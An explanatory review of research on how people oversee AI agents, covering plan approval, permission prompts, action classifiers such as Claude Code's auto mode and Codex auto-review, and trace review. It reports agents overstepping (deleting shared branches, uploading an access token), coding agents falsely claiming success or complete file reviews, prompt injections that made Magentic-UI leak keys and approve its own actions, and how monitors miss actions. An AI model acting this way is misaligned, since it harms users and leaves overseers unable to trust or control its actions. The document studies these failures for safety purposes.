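The developers told the Orchestrator to try its other agents before asking the user for help. They chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt someone. The same lack of data makes Horvitz's rule hard to apply.

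An "action guard" checks each action before it happens. The developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible because it might open a photo gallery or pay for a room. A separate language model judges each of these cases. The user can also list the websites that the agent may visit without asking.

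At the end, Magentic-UI shows its answer and any files it produced. The traveller can open the record of each step, look at screenshots or ask follow-up questions. A follow-up that requires new actions starts another round of planning. If the booking went well, the traveller can save the plan and reuse it for the next conference.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research, reading files and sometimes writing code. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o without a user's help, it answered 30.3% correctly. They then added a simulated user, a second copy of GPT-4o with notes on how a person had solved each problem, and the score rose to 51.9%. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. A simulated user that had no notes but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, raised the score from 30.3% to 42.6%.

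These gains probably overstate what planning and brief help contribute. The simulated user answered whenever Magentic-UI failed to, which happened in 18% of tasks in the version with notes. Those answers could account for most of the 21.6-point improvement. The notes often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user revealed it in up to 6% of the other tasks despite careful instructions not to. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human help because real people can step in at any time, but real people, unlike a simulated user, also get distracted.

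Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They rated it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, although only five thought they would want to use it often. Many edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences, and several wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One wanted it to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. Some complained that their plans were wordy or that the agent ignored their changes.

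In a security test, none of the 24 attack scenarios succeeded against the default settings. With the safeguards switched off, prompt injections got the agent to send out private keys and even to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The security of an approval step therefore depends on the limits that keep the agent from accessing it.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

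Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, and identified four forms of oversight work.

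"A priori control" means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. Some developers spent a long time on this and kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. In co-planning, developers drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small parts that they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the most important code by hand to show the agent what to do. Real-time monitoring was rare, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. Developers talked most about "post hoc review", which means checking the agent's finished work.

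They also took shortcuts in that review. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and one said they looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Others accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the agent's output for signs of trouble, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But relying on the plan is risky. The designers of Magentic-UI found that their agents often did more in a step than its description implied, and could change their approach within a step without telling the Orchestrator. A traveller who checks only the plan would miss an extra purchase the agent made during a step.

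The study can't show how often such shortcuts let errors through, because it relies on what developers said about their work. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the group had generous access to AI tools. Their tasks were also fairly small, so people who supervise longer runs may well work differently.

### Planning and trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of planning in an experiment with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions step by step, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

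The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed about 50% of the time in all four groups, so being able to edit the plan made no difference overall. Someone who trusted every original plan would also score 50%, and most participants came close to doing that. They judged correctly in 75–97% of cases when the original plan was sound, but in only 3–27% when it was flawed.

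Editing made the sound plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It improved one flawed plan, which put two currency transactions into a single step although the agent could take only one action per step. Editing raised that task's success rate from zero to 10–13%. Planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. One participant found it so hard that they mostly left the plans alone because the plans "looked fine".

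Correcting actions during the run worked somewhat better. For a trip to Japan, the agent had a sound plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of participants who could correct its actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. But across all six tasks, step-by-step control did not significantly improve the results.

Even with a top-rated plan, about a third of attempts failed, and nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail in a tool call. People can't catch this kind of error by reviewing the plan, because the agent hasn't written the call yet. For example, a reviewer could approve the step "Book a room for the conference", and the agent could still swap the day and the month when it makes the booking.

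GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the study appeared, and the rigid plan format caused at least one of the flaws. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once the run began. The most important limitation for judging the value of planning is that the requests came from an existing dataset of agent tasks, so participants had no preferences of their own to add.

### What planning does well

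In the Magentic-UI study, people used planning mostly to add preferences. A traveller may be a poor judge of whether a ten-step plan will work, but only they know whether they would pay €210 to avoid an hour's journey. Planning brings out this information before the agent has done much work. Gulati and colleagues found that correcting the goal helps most at this stage.

The quality of the plan also matters. In the experiment by He and colleagues, only 1.8% of attempts with the lowest-rated plans succeeded, compared with about two thirds of attempts with the highest-rated plans. A written plan divides the work into parts that are easier to check and gives people something to compare the result with.

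A planning screen should therefore show the choices that depend on the user, not just a list of steps to approve. For the hotel assistant, it might read: "11 to 14 May. At most €200 a night, including tax. No more than 2 km from the venue. Refundable rooms only." The traveller can correct any of these in seconds. The harness can then compare the dates, price and cancellation terms in the final booking call with the approved ones, and block the payment if they don't match. This would catch a swapped day and month even if the traveller had stopped paying attention.

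## Does approving each action keep people in charge?

Approving each action lets people stop an agent, but they seem to make poor use of that chance. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and fewer than one in seven stopped it. An action classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made its classifier the default, although it is much better at recognising danger than at judging what a user has agreed to.

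### How a permission prompt works

Before the harness executes a tool call, it checks the call against its rules. If the rules require approval, it holds the call and shows the user a message. The harness runs the call if the user approves. If the user refuses, it returns the refusal to the model as the result of that step, and the model then tries something else or stops.

Designers usually require approval for actions that change something or send something out. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, works without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere or use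 a blocked network connection.

Users can also set the rules themselves. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. Someone might let Claude read their calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

An approval can cover one action or many. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that Codex and a similar product, Copilot CLI, separate one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer. Longer approvals reduce interruptions, but they also mean the user approves actions that nobody has seen yet.

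### What an approval has to fix

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery and confirms her identity with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves that she approved the original order, but she has not approved the changes.

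Tsipursky's remedy is to tie each approval to the transaction shown on screen. The approval would lapse if the supplier, destination, total or payment details changed materially. It would also have a time limit, so that approving one payment couldn't authorise another later in the day. The article is an opinion piece and reports no test of these limits, but without them the agent decides how far the user's consent extends.

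In the hotel booking, the exact action might be "Pay Hotel Aurora €567 for one room, 11 to 14 May, non-refundable". The scope is that one payment from that card, and the approval might expire after ten minutes because room prices change. If the price is €612 when the agent tries to pay, the harness should block the payment and show the traveller a new prompt.

When a Codex user overrules a refusal by its automatic reviewer, the override applies only to that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that type of refusal.

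Showing the exact action may still tell the user very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage to files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Prompts showed the commands but not what they would do to the files, and a command of only a few words can run a script without showing what the script contains.

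*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. The clean-up command deletes only files the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another, because each project's settings define what "clean" means. The approval prompts would be identical, so even a user who reads every word can't tell which command will delete the source code. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the user has causal power, because they can block the command, but lacks epistemic access to what it will do.

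Better approval screens might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking each request to the earlier actions it builds on, so that a reviewer can see their combined effect. The traveller might then read, "You have already paid for a room on these nights. This would be a second one."

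### How people answer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. In March the company had put the rate at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. Judging the reviewer requires knowing which three requests were dangerous and how many of them the reviewer stopped.

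Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. People probably look harder at plans, but plans also contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, which rarely happens with a request to run a routine test. The difference in rejection rates is therefore better evidence that people have opinions about plans than that they overlook danger in single actions.

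Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. OpenAI found the same habit in a sizable minority of its own staff. Claude Code's original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required approval for every file edit and shell command, so users could not start a long task and walk away.

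Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust, which could make it a poor reason for a product to offer to stop asking.

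### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how many dangerous requests people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

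The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 of them (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
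| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to allow each command would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would require a prompt for every action. Even this small gain depends on people staying as alert when they know a classifier is also checking.

People also helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, where help was most needed. They stopped 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught, presumably because some commands showed no obvious signs of harm. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only six cases, but the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

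Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because even testers early in a session approved about five in six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would reduce the failures caused by fatigue but wouldn't prevent the rest.

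### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and commissioned the experiment. It also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that at companies that have adopted auto mode (running Claude Code with the classifier), users of the mode ship about 25% more code changes. A slightly favourable design is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but readers have only the company's summary. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier let 11% of the commands through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

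The testers weren't working on their own code, either. A developer who could lose a month's work has more reason to read a prompt than someone who is only being paid a fee. Developers also know their own projects, so they are more likely to notice an odd command. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The 13.6% probably understates how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, but the experiment can't show by how much.

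A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would stop all 1,053 commands. Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms separately, on its staff's ordinary work, and found few.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

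This comparison looks closer to real life, but the users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People may keep manual approval on because they work with live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate for auto mode falls even though nobody is safer. The experiment is better evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

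### How the classifier works

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the classifier and the incidents it was meant to prevent. The company keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls these agents "overeager", meaning that they were trying to help but took initiative the user hadn't intended.

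Overeagerness is one of four reasons Anthropic gives for dangerous actions. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. A prompt injection can redirect it, or its model can pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not see this last case in practice. The classifier should block the action in all four cases, but Anthropic tuned it for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them.

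An action passes through up to three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules that many users write, since these would exempt the most damaging commands from review.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because developers can review and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file.
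3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and leans towards blocking. Any action it allows goes ahead. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

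Anthropic measured the result on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real cases of overstepping, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It cut needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, a drop of about 95%, but it also released about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the first stage had caught.

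The 17% error rate matters more for safety than the other rate, but it is less certain. It is based on only 52 cases, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to notice. About nine of the 52 were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

### Why the classifier ignores the agent's reasons

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and tool results. If the agent has wrongly concluded that an action is acceptable, its explanations could persuade the classifier too, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Tool results are also a risk because they can contain prompt injections.

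Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overstepping cases. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't identify where a detail came from. If the hotel assistant tries to pay Hotel Aurora and the traveller never named a hotel, the classifier can't distinguish a name found in a search from one the model invented.

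When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. The user therefore steps in only as a last resort, and after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again.

### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user, for example, asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the change's recorded history. The classifier treated the request as approval without checking whether it covered an action with such large effects.

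Suppose a traveller tells an assistant, "Sort out my Lisbon trip". The request clearly authorises a search for hotels and might authorise a booking. Whether it authorises cancelling a non-refundable room that the traveller booked last month depends on what the traveller meant, which the conversation may not show. Danger is easier to judge than authorisation because it depends mostly on the action itself.

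Anthropic's instructions to the classifier are already strict. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order. The company tried to reduce the remaining errors by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Stricter wording would presumably block more actions that users want and bring back the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to remove.

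Users also have an advantage over any classifier in judging consent, because they know what they meant. The experiment with 1,053 testers couldn't measure this advantage. Its commands were clearly dangerous and nobody had asked for them, so the testers only had to notice them. A user who reads the prompt may do much better than 13.6% when the question is what they intended.

An independent test suggests that the problem is serious when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the aim clear but not the target, extent or risk of the action. Auto mode missed a large majority of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, far more than Anthropic's 17%. It also blocked many more harmless actions.

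Ji and colleagues say the two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different kinds of work. Every request in their test was deliberately ambiguous, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' real sessions. They also counted every action that changed something, including actions that, by design, never reach the classifier. Their figure is a reasonable measure of how auto mode handled unclear requests in April 2026, but a poor estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

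Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether an upload's destination is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. More context of this kind should help the classifier to recognise danger, but it is less helpful for working out what a user meant.

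Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with the permission checks turned off.

### OpenAI's version

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at OpenAI, in which a second Codex agent decides whether the first may cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

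Trębacz and colleagues took a separate sample of requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This shows how rarely Auto-review would hold up work, but it isn't evidence of safety, because users may have approved the requests by reflex.

OpenAI tested safety on artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in its traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught a similar share, 83%, in real sessions, but the two cannot be ranked because they were tested on different material.

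OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It can therefore check where a hotel's name came from, but it also reads the kind of text that Anthropic keeps from its reviewer to prevent manipulation.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It wrongly approved some commands in testing, and it reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. They also say it can't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

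### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users keep supervising agents after they stop approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (the work between one user message and the next) to interrupting about 9%.

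Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People's reasons for interrupting suggest that most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stop.

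Agents also interrupt themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval in only 11%. These questions address consent where a classifier is weakest, but only if the agent detects its own uncertainty.

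Anthropic argues from this evidence that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators agreed. Its experiment supports the argument for routine prompts, where human review added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. But it doesn't show that people should approve nothing, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it said that auto mode could not replace careful human review of such changes.

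### Fewer prompts that say more

A designer could keep approval prompts only for actions that can't be undone, as Magentic-UI's action guard tries to do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, which would mean about one prompt per 125 actions. This figure is rough because a model made the estimate and it covers many different products.

Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the testers approved five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they were tired. The remaining prompts therefore need to give people more information than the command itself. Wu and colleagues tested this idea on an AI reviewer. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project with no network access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the command's effects, such as which files it changed and whether it tried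 to contact another computer. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% with no approval. With six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, the figure was between 14.8% and 21.2%. Most of these systems were only slightly better than no approval, and one was worse.

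A second benchmark paired each dangerous task with a safe one that had the same request and the same command. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe commands because it could not tell them from the dangerous ones. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe commands and still stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe commands. The reviewer had lacked information that stricter judgement could not have replaced.

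Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark themselves and ran each task only once. They also tested software rather than people, who might skim a report of effects as readily as a command. But a person who sees only the command lacks the same information the software did, so a report of effects gives them at least something to judge.

Caper can try out an action only if its effects stay inside the copy, as when it deletes a file. It can't try out a payment to a hotel, so the prompt would have to show the traveller the hotel's terms instead.

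## Can people check an agent's work from its record?

People can find some of an agent's mistakes in its trace, but they miss many. In one small study, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, and a redesigned display left that number unchanged while making them more confident. Many users skip the trace and read only the agent's closing report, which often contains a claim that the trace doesn't support. A newer approach uses software to pick out the few decisions that a person should check. This helps, but the software still misses many of those decisions and raises a lot of false alarms.

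### What a trace contains

A trace usually starts with the agent's plan, then lists each action with the agent's stated reason and the result. Agents that use a web browser add screenshots, and many group their actions under short summaries. The hotel assistant's trace would include its inbox search, the email it took the dates from, every page of hotel results, the booking form and the confirmation.

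Few people could read an agent's entire record. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 records of real coding sessions for *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* The records averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 40,000 words, which would take nearly three hours to read. The longest was six times the average length.

A summary is quicker to read but leaves out details that would reveal errors. "Found the conference dates and booked a refundable room nearby" reads the same whether the assistant used the right email or the wrong one. The record can also be false. In one test, an agent's log listed three items added to a restaurant order. The user believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

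### The aquarium passes

That test comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Errors remained in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year.

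The calculation is simple:

saving = 4 × (2*a* + *c* + *t*) − *p*

Here *a* is the price of an adult day ticket, *c* and *t* are the prices for the older and younger child, and *p* is the total cost of the passes. Finding the right prices is the hard part. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. If the estimate for one child is $5 too low, the saving will be $20 too low.

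The aquarium also charges different prices on different days, and a $5 difference in the adult price changes the answer by $40. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

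Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways to condense the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text with citations explained the answer and linked its phrases to screenshots. A requirements list showed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The agent's assumptions were listed below it. The researchers made all three displays by hand, and participants could still open the full trace. For each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

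| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements list | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The requirements list looks best, but the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Even if every judgement were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the flowchart and the list about one time in seven. Each display also had different questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The ranking is mainly a reason to test the requirements list further.

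A more robust result is that, with every display, people were much better at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones. People showed the same imbalance when judging plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju.

### A clearer display and more confidence

In the last study, the researchers attached the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, so that readers could click a requirement to see the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

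Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages show that both extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants no longer rejected with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

Participants' confidence changed more. With the ordinary trace, they rated their confidence at 5.0 out of 7 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful sign that they should look again. With the new display, their confidence when accepting a wrong answer rose to 4.8, about the same as the 4.7 for a right answer, so doubt was no longer a useful sign.

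The ticks may be part of the cause. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly judged to be met still got a green tick. If the hotel assistant measured the distance from the wrong conference venue, the traveller would see a tick beside "within 2 km of the venue".

The new display did have one advantage, in that people using it who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 for those using the ordinary trace.

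All these comparisons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, and that rise appeared in one of several subgroups the researchers examined. Studies of 12 people are useful for showing that a failure happens and finding out why, but they can't measure how common it is. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. Ordinary users may therefore miss more errors, although people who use a display every day might get better at using it.

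### Why a wrong answer can look right

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when its series of steps is sensible, and a flowchart shows which steps it took much more clearly than how well it carried them out. Leaving the process out isn't a good solution, because some participants felt lost without it, and they went back to the full trace more often with the requirements list than with the other two displays. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

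Other errors come from assumptions that nobody sees. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all prices on one page. It consistently assumed the opposite on the aquarium's website, where visitors must tick a box to get resident prices. It seems to have taken the easiest route through each website regardless of where the family lived, though either trace would look coherent on its own.

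Participants liked having assumptions listed, and some used the list to find errors. But a list can only include assumptions that somebody has recognised, and in these studies the researchers did that by hand. An agent that doesn't realise there are two Lisbon conferences won't list its choice between them or ask about it.

A trace also records only what the agent did, so it has no entry for a website the agent never visited or a part of a page it didn't scroll to. In the tuna task, the agent usually missed recipes because it hadn't scrolled to the appetiser section. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. If the hotel assistant reports "no refundable rooms within 2 km", it may have searched five booking sites and found none, or one page may have failed to load. The last display partly addressed this problem by marking requirements as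 met, contradicted or unknown, which separates "the hotel doesn't allow refunds" from "the agent couldn't find the refund policy".

Finally, people change their minds about what counts as correct. Participants added dishes after seeing the menu, asked for a different format once they saw the output, or decided that five of the six tuna recipes were good enough. An agent's work can therefore match the original request but not what the person now wants. For this reason, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to stay important even as models improve. Participants wanted to change an assumption or go back to a particular step and have the agent continue from there, so that a late change of mind would take much less work to accommodate.

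### Whether agents report their own work accurately

Most users will start with the agent's closing report, so it matters whether the report is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. It found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

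In one case, a user's program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim about the effect was false, and this came to light only because the user restarted the server.

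The 37% figure is the share of reports with at least one false claim, not the share of claims that are false. If a typical report made ten independent claims, an error rate below 5% per claim would be enough to produce it. The 37% figure is still the more relevant one for a user who acts on the whole report.

Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated success. Dealing with a case took 4.3 more user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of agent time. These cases include only errors that users noticed, so they don't show the effects of unnoticed errors.

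Agents' reports of their own thoroughness seem particularly unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a billing service that needed a security audit. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, and on this lenient measure the agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In just over half of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in more than a quarter it did not mention the unread files.

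Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reviews. Making agents share the work with helper agents led them to open more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose it at least 83% of the time.

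Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 68% is not an estimate for everyday work. The researchers suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. OpenAI said it trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so if that training helped, the benefit didn't carry over to this kind of work.

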